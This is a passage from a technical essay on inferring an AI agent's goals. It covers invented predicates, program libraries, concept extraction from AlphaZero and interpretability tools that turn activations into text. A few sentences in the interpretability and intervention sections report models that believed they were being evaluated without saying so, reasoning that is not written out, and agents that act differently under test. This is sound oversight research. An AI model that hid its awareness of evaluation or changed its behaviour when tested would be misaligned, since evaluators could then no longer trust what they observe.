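|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | Low β | A person | A network trained on traces | No separate check |
| Yang and colleagues | A success and a failure that look alike | A language model | The same language model | Agreement with all attempts |
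| Liang and colleagues | None needed; proposals in every round | A language model | A program that can query a vision-language model | Better predictions, minus a penalty for complexity |
| Wang and colleagues | None needed; proposals come first | A language model | A classifier trained on effects | Low training error and better plans |

In the last three systems, people supply the goals, and the invented predicates help a robot reach them. UniPred must also be given the predicates that define its goals. These systems are evidence that machines can invent useful predicates, which could be added to a goal language, but not that machines can discover what another agent wants.

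### Why CoinRun's training levels trigger nothing

Suppose that researchers use β to detect missing goals in V1. Each goal program scores a run as 0 or 1. If the agent satisfies a goal in a fraction s of its runs and some form of comparison play does so in a fraction q, the best estimate is

β = ln( s(1 − q) / (q(1 − s)) ).

β is zero when the agent satisfies the goal no more often than the comparison does. The table applies this to the CoinRun agent. The figures of 59.1% and 55.5% are the results from the 2023 experiment described earlier, and the others are made up for illustration.

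| Goal | Levels | Agent succeeds | Comparison succeeds | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the coin | Training | 98% | 6.25% (aimless play) | 6.6 |
| Touch the coin | Coin moved | 59.1% | 6.25% (aimless play) | 3.1 |
| Touch the coin | Coin moved | 59.1% | 55.5% (random play toward the right) | 0.15 |
| Never touch an enemy | Coin moved | 95% | 40% (aimless play) | 3.3 |

In the training levels, "touch the coin" explains the behavior almost perfectly, so β is high and nothing triggers an invention.

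Contradictory pairs would not help either. A pair could reveal the wall goal only if one run reached the coin but not the wall, or the wall but not the coin. The coin is always next to the wall in training, so such runs hardly ever occur. When two goals coincide in all the data, a method that relies on failures of explanation cannot tell them apart.

Even if someone suggested the wall predicate, the fourth step would reject it. The predicate would not improve any prediction, so a rule that favors fewer predicates, such as ExoPredicator's, would remove it.

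Moving the coin makes detection possible but not certain, because an agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. Compared with aimless play, the moved-coin runs give a β of 3.1, which could mean that the agent wants the coin but is not very good at getting it. The misfit is obvious only when the runs are compared with random play toward the right, and a researcher who chose that comparison would already half suspect the answer. The goal of avoiding enemies also has a fairly high β, because the agent does avoid them. A threshold of 2 would therefore not trigger an invention unless the researcher chose the right comparison.

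A more sensitive method, in the style of SkillWrapper, would look for runs that V1 cannot distinguish. Running to the right wall untouched and standing still at the start are one such pair, and the agent regularly does the first but never the second. But this method could be too sensitive. If the agent never hops on the spot and another player does, V1 may be unable to distinguish their runs either, and the system might invent a predicate for hopping. SkillWrapper avoids this problem because its robot can observe whether each attempt succeeds, which a researcher cannot do for the agent's runs without knowing its goal.

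If researchers do notice the misfit, they could compare the agent's runs and propose the predicate "at the right wall". They could ground it by computing it from the grid of cells, or by placing the agent at the wall and recording traces that lead away from it. V1 would then have nine symbols, and the goal `eventually at-wall` would take 6.3 bits, compared with 9.5 for "touch the coin".

That comparison is misleading because it leaves out the bits needed to specify the new atom, which have to be counted just as those in an abstraction's definition are. If the atom takes 40 bits, the wall goal starts about 37 bits behind. At the earlier rate of 5 bits for each run past a misplaced coin, eight runs would be enough to justify the atom.

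SkillWrapper's experiments suggest a way to obtain such runs before anyone suspects the wall. Researchers could generate levels that place every known object in new surroundings. Because V1 has a symbol for the coin, this procedure would move the coin away from the wall even though V1 has no symbol for walls. It would be less useful for reward-seeking language models, because new combinations of tasks do not vary what a model believes about its grader.

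### What the sensors record and who labels the test

An invented test can depend only on what the observations include. Bobu and colleagues emphasize in their journal version that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, even if a neural network combines them. Learning features from the raw state relaxes this limit, but the features can still use only the information in that state. Their robot could learn to avoid the laptop because its 27 input numbers included the positions of the objects in the scene. Without those positions, no number of traces could have taught it to keep its distance from a laptop that might be anywhere.

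However, more inputs are not always better. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train their network on positions and orientations together, because the two were correlated in misleading ways, so they used only positions for some features and only orientations for others. This choice is easy only for someone who already knows what the missing feature concerns, such as a laptop, and someone studying an unknown goal does not know this.

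Knowing what a new test means is also difficult. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a person teaches the feature and so already has a name for it. In *SkillWrapper* and *ExoPredicator*, a language model names the test and a model also judges when it is true, so the test is limited to concepts that the models can recognize.

UniPred's classifiers depend less on familiar concepts, but their meaning is also less certain. If a robot never closes its gripper without picking something up, "holding something" and "the gripper is closed" have the same pattern of effects, so a classifier that learned either one would have a low error. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the coin and the wall, but within a single predicate. We could not tell from the name the language model suggested which property the classifier had learned.

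### Mistakes that look like a missing goal

β has the same ambiguity as any other measure of poor fit, since a low value can come from a missing goal or from clumsy pursuit of an expressible one. Suppose that aimless play touches the coin in one run out of sixteen. A clumsy agent that wants the coin and gets it 20% of the time has a β of 1.3. A skillful agent that wants the wall and happens to touch the coin 20% of the time has exactly the same β.

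SkillWrapper's triggers rely on the assumption that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a robot's grip sometimes slips at random, a success and a failure can look alike even with a perfect vocabulary. The system therefore discards small groups of unusual effects as noise. That is reasonable when a robot is learning about its skills, but in goal inference it could discard the few runs in which an agent reveals an unusual goal. ExoPredicator gives each process a probability of having its effect, so it can treat an occasional failure as chance.

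Easier levels can help separate the two explanations. If the agent's goal is the coin but it jumps badly, it should collect almost every coin on flat ground a step or two off its path. If its goal is the wall, it will go past these coins too. Langosco and colleagues had good evidence for the second explanation, because their agent handled the obstacles skillfully while ignoring the coin.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to rule out. Suppose an agent wants coins but fails to recognize them against a dark background, so it goes past them even in the easiest levels. A system might then invent a test for dark backgrounds and infer that the agent wants only coins in bright places. The new test would improve predictions on fresh levels, so the fourth step would keep it, even though it describes what the agent can recognize and not what it wants.

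## Vocabulary from language models and from the agent's own representations

A system can check whether a new test improves its predictions only after someone or something has proposed the test. Given a program or a recording, a language model can suggest words from human language, which has words for far more concepts than any group of designers would list. Another possible source is the agent's own neural network, which may contain concepts that nobody has named.

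### Abstractions that match words

Compression can favor an abstraction that is too narrow. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* gives an example from drawing. If the sides of every polygon so far have length 3, compression may favor a function that takes only the number of sides as an argument. A programmer would probably make the length an argument too, but that would make the existing programs longer. The same problem arises in V1 between `safely`, which always avoids the enemy, and the more general `get-avoiding`.

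The paper's system, LAPS (Language for Abstraction and Program Search), gives DreamCoder a written description of each task, such as "large six gon". It models a program p and its description d together:

P(p, d | L) = P(p | L) × P(d | p, L).

The first factor is DreamCoder's usual prior. The second comes from a simple translation model, which estimates how likely each library function is to produce each word. When LAPS chooses abstractions, it rewards compression and favors functions that correspond closely to single words.

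In V1, a typical description might be "get the key and avoid the enemy". With `safely`, one function has to account for both "avoid" and "enemy", while `get-avoiding` leaves "enemy" its own symbol. The descriptions could therefore favor `get-avoiding`, even though every program in the corpus that uses the pattern avoids the enemy. Prospective compression needs this kind of outside information.

LAPS also uses the descriptions to guide its search. It treats an unfamiliar word in a description as probably referring to a function it has rarely used. The table gives the share of new tasks that each version solved. The drawing results are averages over several runs.

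| Version | Text editing | Drawing | Questions about scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder without descriptions | 33.4% | 42.6% | 73.9% |
| Descriptions guide the search | 52.2% | 52.9% | 88.1% |
| Also uses the assumption about new words | 57.0% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Also matches abstractions to words | 54.6% | 82.0% | 95.9% |

Most of the improvement in text editing and drawing came from better search. Matching abstractions to words clearly helped only with scenes. But LAPS's final libraries were better than DreamCoder's even without descriptions. A plain search solved 62.2% of the drawing tasks with the best LAPS library and 41.4% with DreamCoder's best.

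These results also depended on who wrote the descriptions. The researchers generated them from templates, so the words already divided each task into sensible parts. When they trained LAPS on descriptions written by crowd workers, its best drawing score fell from 98.2% to 58.6%, not far above DreamCoder's best of 49.6%. In goal inference, descriptions would be available for goals that people have already stated, but an agent's behavior comes with no description.

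### A language model that searches and names

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the small translation model with large language models. In each round, LILO uses a language model to write a program for each task description, then runs a slower search that does not depend on language. Stitch compresses the solutions, and a language model gives each new abstraction a name and a short explanation. LILO rebuilds its library from the base language every round, so it can drop a poor abstraction from an early round.

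In the text-editing tasks, Stitch extracted the expression "a or e or i or o or u", and the language model named it `vowel_regex`. Later programs used it to define consonants. The base language could express this expression without the new name, but a blind search would have to consider about 12 million ways to combine five letters. The language model wrote it quickly because it already had the concept of a vowel.

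LILO solved 77.1% of the text-editing tasks on average, compared with 43.9% for a version of DreamCoder that also used descriptions. But a language model with no library solved 76.1%, so the library added almost nothing. It helped more on the drawing tasks, where LILO solved 48.9% and the language model alone solved 32.1%, although LILO's results varied widely between runs.

The names also affected performance. When Grand and colleagues gave the language model abstractions with labels such as `fn_42` and switched off the slower search, it solved only 53.2% of the text-editing tasks, far fewer than with no library at all. Proper names raised this to 62.9%. In drawing they made no difference, and Grand and colleagues blame errors in the documentation. For example, the language model wrote that one polygon function doubles a length that actually stays constant. A goal library with such an error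 would mislead both the search and the people who read its results. (The search used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.)

### Why some learned libraries are readable

A library may also be readable because compression has produced concepts that people already use. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, studied this with patterns of red and white squares on a 4 × 4 grid. The researchers covered one square at a time and asked participants what color it should be if a very simple rule had generated the pattern. Each answer became part of the pattern that the next participant saw. They kept the 500 most common patterns, asked other people to describe them, and had DreamCoder write programs to draw them.

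Patterns with short human descriptions tended to have short programs, but only if DreamCoder could learn a library. Without a library, the correlation was not significant, and it was significantly weaker than with one (p = 0.0034). In one case, a learned function drew the shape that a participant called a "U shape".

This is good evidence that compression and human language can arrive at the same abstractions, but people had effectively chosen the corpus by favoring patterns that looked simple to them. Kumar and colleagues collected no descriptions of other patterns, so their result does not show that compression produces readable concepts regardless of the data. A library learned from an agent with unusual goals might be much harder to read.

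### Are a language model's blind spots smaller?

A language model can propose concepts for a goal language after seeing what the agent does, while designers have to choose the vocabulary in advance. V1's designers left out walls, but almost any language model that saw the CoinRun agent would suggest them. Language models also produced GRACE's reward functions and SkillWrapper's predicates after seeing specific examples to explain.

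Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, even one it has no word for, though perhaps at great length. If so, English is more like V2 than V1, because it can express the right concept but the description may be too long to find. A language model would rarely propose a concept that takes a page to explain.

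Two experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. Without the search that ignores language, LILO's success rate on drawing tasks fell from 48.9% to 21.0%. Grand and colleagues explain that some program structures, such as those for snowflakes and staircases, are hard to infer from language alone.

Kumar and colleagues found that human concepts can also hurt performance. They trained neural network agents to uncover the red squares in a pattern while avoiding the white ones. Some also had to predict a numerical summary of people's descriptions of the patterns. This made them better at patterns that people had produced but worse at patterns with similar overall statistics that a neural network had produced (p = 0.021). The descriptions directed the agents toward regularities that people notice and away from others.

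Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree with the view that the gap will close by itself as better models come to share our concepts. They point out that meaningless changes to a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and they expect systems with superhuman abilities to develop concepts that people lack.

A language model's breadth removes many accidental omissions, such as the missing wall in V1. It is less likely to help with concepts that human writing rarely describes. Using several language models would not solve this, since they all learn largely from human text. How much this limitation matters probably depends on the agent. An agent trained on human writing may want things that people have words for, but one that learned by playing against itself has less reason to share our concepts.

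### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess in this way, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's neural network and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

When the network processes a chess position x, each layer produces a long list of numbers, z(x), called its activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the space of these lists. The concept is strongly present in a position if the product v · z(x) is high. They found and selected these directions in four steps:

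1. **Choose difficult positions.** They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed on the best move. This favors concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. **Compare plans.** AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible sequences of moves. For each position, the researchers looked for a direction that scores higher along the sequence AlphaZero prefers than along worse ones. They favored vectors with few nonzero entries, and reversed the comparison to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.
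3. **Teach another network.** An earlier version of AlphaZero studied positions in which the concept was prominent. The researchers then tested whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Check for novelty.** They kept only concepts that AlphaZero's games captured better than human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

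For the fourth step, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from top-level human games. From the activations, they calculated a set of basic directions for each collection. They then tried to rebuild every concept vector v as a weighted sum of k directions from one collection or the other:

novelty(v) = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

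The errors are squared distances between v and the best weighted sum. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k the researchers tried.

This test doesn't show that a concept is absent from human games, because a concept passes even if human games capture it only slightly less well. The "human" directions also come from AlphaZero's network as it processes human games, not from measurements of people. Players may understand an idea that rarely arises in their games.

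There is some evidence that AlphaZero's games involve more concepts than human games. In the layer the researchers focused on, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. But the number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

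Each test had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest improvement amounts to a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues compared their student networks with others that studied random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Part of the grandmasters' improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

The grandmasters' comments are more informative. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, which later allows a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. A grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and a pawn advance in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues note that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The concept in these two puzzles, for example, was closely related to gaining space. Some of the concepts may therefore be closer to new abstractions than to new atoms.

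### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that such concepts need new words. If researchers label part of a network "sentiment", they may assume that this part represents what they mean by the word. They are more likely to remember to check if the word is unfamiliar.

One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers train only the new word's embedding on examples, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

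In one experiment, Google's Gemma model answered each question several times and rated its own answers. The researchers trained a new word to favor the highest-rated answer over the lowest-rated one. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" this word. The difference is small, partly because Gemma rates most answers 4. But when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often its lowest-rated answers, so the word did capture something about the model's standards.

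Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers. On average, a new word moved Gemma's behavior 92% of the way from its default to the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, then replaced the word with a description based on its answers. The descriptions achieved 83% of the change, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

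Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It reliably changes behavior, but it would be a risky name for a goal primitive because someone who read "lack" in a goal program would misunderstand it.

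The longer descriptions may also look more accurate than they are. Gemini wrote them from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and those answers sometimes showed the behavior as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with a new word that made Gemma use "like" more often.

They also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept with no ordinary name. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This concept could be an atom in a goal language because a computer can check it exactly, even though a person could not judge it by reading. However, the researchers chose this concept and the seven simple ones themselves, so their experiments show how to name a concept but not how to discover an agent's unknown goal.

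### Translating internal activity into text

More recent methods do not require researchers to choose a concept first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe the model's activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Both copies are rewarded when the reconstruction is accurate.

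During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In a separate test, automated investigators that used the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. In principle, the two copies could start to rely on words like "lack", which carry information between models but mislead people. Even so, the descriptions became more informative over training in three models.

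Another approach, the Jacobian lens, looks for words that correspond to the activations in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. It has to filter out spurious words, and like the text descriptions, it uses an existing vocabulary to express what it finds.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks toward research that can help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will write out less of their thinking as they improve. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve,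 evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Such tools can suggest what to test for, but a plausible sentence about a model's thoughts is not sufficient evidence of its goal.

### Turning a direction into a test

A goal program has to score any trajectory, including ones the agent never took. An internal direction v can provide a test for this, for example by making `at-wall` true of a screen x whenever v · z(x) is above a chosen threshold. Researchers can run the agent's network on any screen, so they can evaluate the test on any trajectory. If the test's value differs between two trajectories with the same touch record, it adds an atom that V1 lacked.

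An advantage of using the agent's own network is that a test based on its activations could express the goal of touching whatever the agent recognizes as a coin. This would fit the agent that wants coins but overlooks them against a dark background.

The disadvantage is that such a test is long and hard to read. The AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers, so it takes 14 bits to identify one of them. Listing the positions of 100 nonzero entries would take 1,400 bits, before stating their values. At the earlier rate of 5 bits per run, it would take 280 runs past a misplaced coin to justify an atom this long. It would be better to find out which screens activate the direction and write a short test that gives the same results.

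### Representing a concept and pursuing it

Even a perfect test would not show that the agent wants what the test detects. The CoinRun agent has to detect enemies to dodge them, but it does not want enemies. Schut and colleagues also point out that a network may represent a concept without using it in its decisions.

They checked for this by amplifying concepts, which means mixing a small amount of the concept vector into the activations:

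z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v.

Here α and β set the strength of the change, and the fraction scales the vector to the length of the activations. Amplifying a chess concept made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector matched the concept accurately. But these puzzles tested strategic themes that people had already labeled, so they provide no direct evidence that the new concepts affect AlphaZero's play in the same way.

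Amplifying a concept shows that it influences an agent's behavior, but not that the agent pursues it. For example, amplifying "enemy nearby" might make the CoinRun agent jump, but that wouldn't mean the agent seeks enemies. The second step of Schut and colleagues' method is more informative because it looks for concepts that are stronger in the plans AlphaZero chooses than in those it rejects. However, a concept that usually accompanies the real reason for a choice would also pass this test.

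Suppose researchers have found a direction for the right wall in an agent that always ran to the wall in training. Three explanations are possible:

| Role of the wall | Does changing the direction affect the agent's actions? | Does the agent still go to the wall if it can see the coin elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent detects the wall but moves right regardless | No | Yes |
| The agent uses the wall as a clue to where the coin is | Yes | No |
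| The agent wants to reach the wall | Yes | Yes |

Neither test is enough by itself, and the evidence can conflict, as it did for the CoinRun agent at the passable wall.

A concept may also represent a means rather than a final goal. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero always has the final goal of getting the best possible result, and that its concepts reflect intermediate goals such as controlling more of the board. A goal program for "gain space" might predict many of its moves but would fail in positions where gaining space loses the game. To tell a means from an end, researchers need situations in which the means no longer helps, as with the agent that collected far more keys than it could use.

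Beliefs and goals are especially easy to confuse in language models. A model that believes it is being evaluated does not necessarily want to please the evaluator, and a well-intentioned model may know what its grader rewards. A translation of the model's activations could supply the atom that a language of task outcomes lacks, one for what the model thinks the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues' experiment provides the other part of the evidence by changing that belief and measuring whether the model's behavior changes too.

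## How to test whether an invented primitive adds a new goal

Studies of two language-model systems for mathematics suggest that a growing library of primitives and better results are weak evidence that a system is learning new concepts.

### Growing libraries with almost no reuse

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines two systems whose developers had reported higher accuracy from library learning. LEGO-Prover, one of the two, writes proofs for the proof checker Isabelle and stores lemmas, which are smaller proved statements, for later problems. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them reached the final step of a successful proof, where the model could have used them. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When the researchers searched for lemma names alone, they found only six that appeared in two solutions.

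TroVE writes Python functions for reuse in later questions. On 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, its final libraries held only 15 functions. Correct solutions reused these functions three times in all, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

A library might also help indirectly, for example if old lemmas serve as models for new ones. To check this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each LEGO-Prover problem its own store, so that lemmas could not pass between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the full system. For TroVE, they replaced the five attempts per question that draw on the library with five that do not. The version without reuse did better in three of the four subjects they tested, and significantly better in two.

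They acknowledge that 12 problems give a library little chance to prove useful. They also leave open whether the systems could learn a library from more suitable tasks. The MATH questions seem too varied for learning a library, and Python's standard libraries cover much of what the questions have in common.

### The same computing budget

The libraries contributed little to the higher accuracy, and *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) identifies extra computation as the likely cause. The paper compares LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts a model for a proof and has no library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 times as much computation as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini.

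| Model and share of the test problems | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, the library seems to help when both methods get the same number of attempts, but the advantage disappears when they get the same budget. The researchers also measured how much of each lemma reappeared in a solution, allowing for edits. The lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved often reappeared at least partly in one solution, but they were no more likely than other lemmas to reappear in two, so the system was breaking problems into parts rather than building up a library.

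TroVE's advantage shrank in the same way. Its developers had reported 20% accuracy on MATH, against 12% without a library. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) gave both versions 15 model calls per question, and the version without a library reached 24%. TroVE reached 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it chose its final answer, and the difference was not significant.

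These experiments used older models, and newer systems do reuse what they store. In *VeriBase*, 173 of 661 successful solutions explicitly cite a theorem from the library, and 117 cite library code. One model timed out on a task without the library but finished the same task in 213 seconds with the library.

*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) reports results for 522 software tasks at several budgets. At about $1.37 per task, the system scored 0.44 with its library and 0.31 without it. So a library can be worth its cost, but the paper notes that this comparison does not show whether reuse changes the search space.

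Counting reuse also doesn't show whether a primitive adds a new goal. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) defines a reuse rate, the share of a library's tools that a system has successfully reused at least k times. This measure would reveal the lack of reuse in a library like LEGO-Prover's, but a primitive that only renames a popular old goal could be reused more than any other.

### Three candidates and five tests

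Five tests, in order of increasing effort, can distinguish a new goal from a renamed one. They are easiest to compare on three candidates from the CoinRun example:

- `prize` is the output of a neural network, added to V1 as an atom. Its inventors do not know what it detects, but it is true exactly when the agent touches the coin.
- `agent-in` and `blocked` are the two abstractions that shorten "reach the right wall" in V2.
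- `at-wall` is a test of the agent's position, computed from the screen and added to V1 as an atom.

| Test | `prize` in V1 | `agent-in` and `blocked` in V2 | `at-wall` in V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the old language express the goal? | Yes, in 3 symbols | Yes, in 25 symbols | No |
| How long does the search take? | Under a millisecond, before and after | 10²⁴ years before, three weeks after | Impossible before, under a millisecond after |
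| Does it predict unseen behavior better? | No | Yes, if the search now finds the wall goal | Yes, if the coin has moved |
| Do interventions favor the new goal over the old one? | The two never disagree | Yes | Yes |
| What does removing it cost at equal compute? | Nothing | The goal is out of reach | The goal has no program |

The search times assume a million strings per second and leave out the time needed to invent the primitive.

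### Replacing the primitive by its definition

Abstractions are easy to test. Expanding `agent-in` and `blocked` gives the original 25-symbol program, so they form a definitional extension, and V2 could already express the goal without them.

`prize` and `at-wall` have no definitions to substitute, so researchers can instead look for two trajectories that every program in the old language scores alike but the new atom scores differently. Every V1 program scores two trajectories alike if they have the same touch record. For `at-wall`, one such pair is running to the right wall untouched and standing still, and this pair alone proves that V1 lacked the test.

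No such pair exists for `prize`, but failing to find one would not prove this. Finding an old expression that matches the new atom everywhere, in this case `touch coin`, would be more convincing. A real network would make occasional mistakes, which would complicate the comparison. If it sometimes responded to a yellow gem, it would technically be a new atom, but in practice it would be a faulty copy of `touch coin`.

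This test is also too easy to pass. An atom that is true whenever the top left pixel is blue would give V1 new programs, but no agent is likely to care about that pixel. The remaining tests are needed to check whether a new distinction is relevant to the agent's goal.

### Rank and search time

The second test measures how many programs the search tries before it finds the goal, and where the goal ranks. `prize` shortens "touch the coin" from three symbols to two. V1 has only 584 strings of up to three symbols, so the goal was never hard to find. The two abstractions in V2 make a far greater difference, even though they add no goals.

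A better rank alone is weak evidence, because any abbreviation shifts the prior odds toward the goals that use it. Researchers should therefore report the goal's rank under the old prior too, if the old language can express the goal. They should also count the time spent inventing the primitive. With `at-wall`, the program has two symbols, but someone first has to propose the test and connect it to the screen.

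### Predicting unseen behavior

For the third test, researchers infer a goal from some of the agent's runs and calculate how probable that goal makes the remaining runs. A thousand meaningless atoms will probably include a few that fit the first set of runs by chance, but these should fail to fit the remaining runs.

The second set must contain new kinds of situations. `at-wall`, for example, improves predictions only on levels where the coin is away from the wall.

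A fair test of an abstraction compares the best program the search finds with it to the best program found without it. The wall goal itself makes the same predictions under either name.

### Intervening where the goals disagree

An atom that describes what the agent can see, such as the one for dark backgrounds in the earlier example, can also give good predictions. The fourth test therefore changes the environment so that the new goal and its best rival lead to different behavior.

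After many runs in which the agent passes misplaced coins, the best rival may be a different V1 program from the goal the researchers started with, such as `always not touch enemy`. In a level without enemies, every run satisfies this goal, so it predicts aimless play. If aimless play reaches the wall in one run out of sixteen, each run in which the agent goes to the wall adds 4 bits of evidence for the wall as the goal.

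*RevengeBench* measures how much interventions add to observation, though for policies rather than goals. Rahmani and colleagues collected 75 programs that language models had written to play five games. Another language model watches a hidden program play and tries to write code that chooses the same actions. It gets five rounds of 20 recorded games each. In the active version, it can also write up to five opponents per round to draw out informative behavior.

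The table gives the average distance between the reconstructed actions and the real ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Interventions clearly helped one model but hardly helped the others. The design of the experiments seems to matter. GPT-5 wrote a cautious opponent meant to survive long enough to put the hidden program in many positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that stood still.

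These modest gains probably understate the value of interventions for goal inference. The final scores come from games against the same pool of opponents the models had already watched, so passive observation covered most of what they needed to predict. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the wall are never separated, so a single intervention can show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the wall when no amount of passive observation of those levels could.

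Rahmani and colleagues also point out that different programs can behave almost identically within a limited number of games, so the best result may be a set of equivalent programs. Their targets were fixed and did not hide their strategies, but an agent that recognized a test might behave differently during it.

### Removing the primitive

The last test is to delete the primitive and repeat the whole inference with the same total amount of computation. The version without the primitive should also get the computing time that went into inventing it, which the first evaluations of LEGO-Prover left out. The computation needed to use the library counts too. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that an agent may put more effort into searching a library of proofs than it saves by reusing them.

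Removing an abstraction from the library also shows whether the search needs it. The wall goal takes 20 symbols to write without `blocked` and 13 without `agent-in`. Trying every 13-symbol string at a million per second would take about 1.7 million years, so the search can finish in three weeks only if the library has both abstractions.

A library can also appear useful because it already contains the answer to the task. If researchers extracted `blocked` from a program for the same agent, finding that agent's goal again would not show that the library is useful. *Harness^2* (2026) controls for this by repeating each task with its own entry removed from the library. The repeated run can still use entries from later tasks, and a second attempt may succeed by luck. A stricter test would use only entries from earlier tasks and, to check for luck, also repeat the task with the library intact.

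### A probability for a goal invented after the data

Even if `at-wall` passes these tests, researchers still have to decide how probable the wall goal is compared with the old goals. Bayes' rule does not help, because the goal was not on the list when they assigned the priors.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, propose adding a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all. In their example, a food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen follows the rules and about 1 in 3,000 if it does not.

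The dirty kitchen is now over three million times as probable as the clean one, if the two started out equal. But the result is surprising either way, so she considers a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. Contaminated strips would give the result a probability of 1. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

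The new hypothesis doesn't change the comparison between the old ones. If it receives probability p, each old hypothesis keeps a fraction 1 − p of what it had, so for any two old hypotheses A and B,

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

Economists call this rule reverse Bayesianism, after *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), which developed it as a theory of how beliefs change when people become aware of new possibilities. The rule preserves the ratios among the probabilities of the old possibilities when new ones appear, just as Bayes' rule preserves the ratios among those that remain when evidence rules some out.

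Philosophers disagree about whether the rule always holds. A discovery may also bring ordinary evidence about the old hypotheses, which complicates the rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalizes it to include such cases, with a separate step for the evidence.

### Why abstractions break the rule

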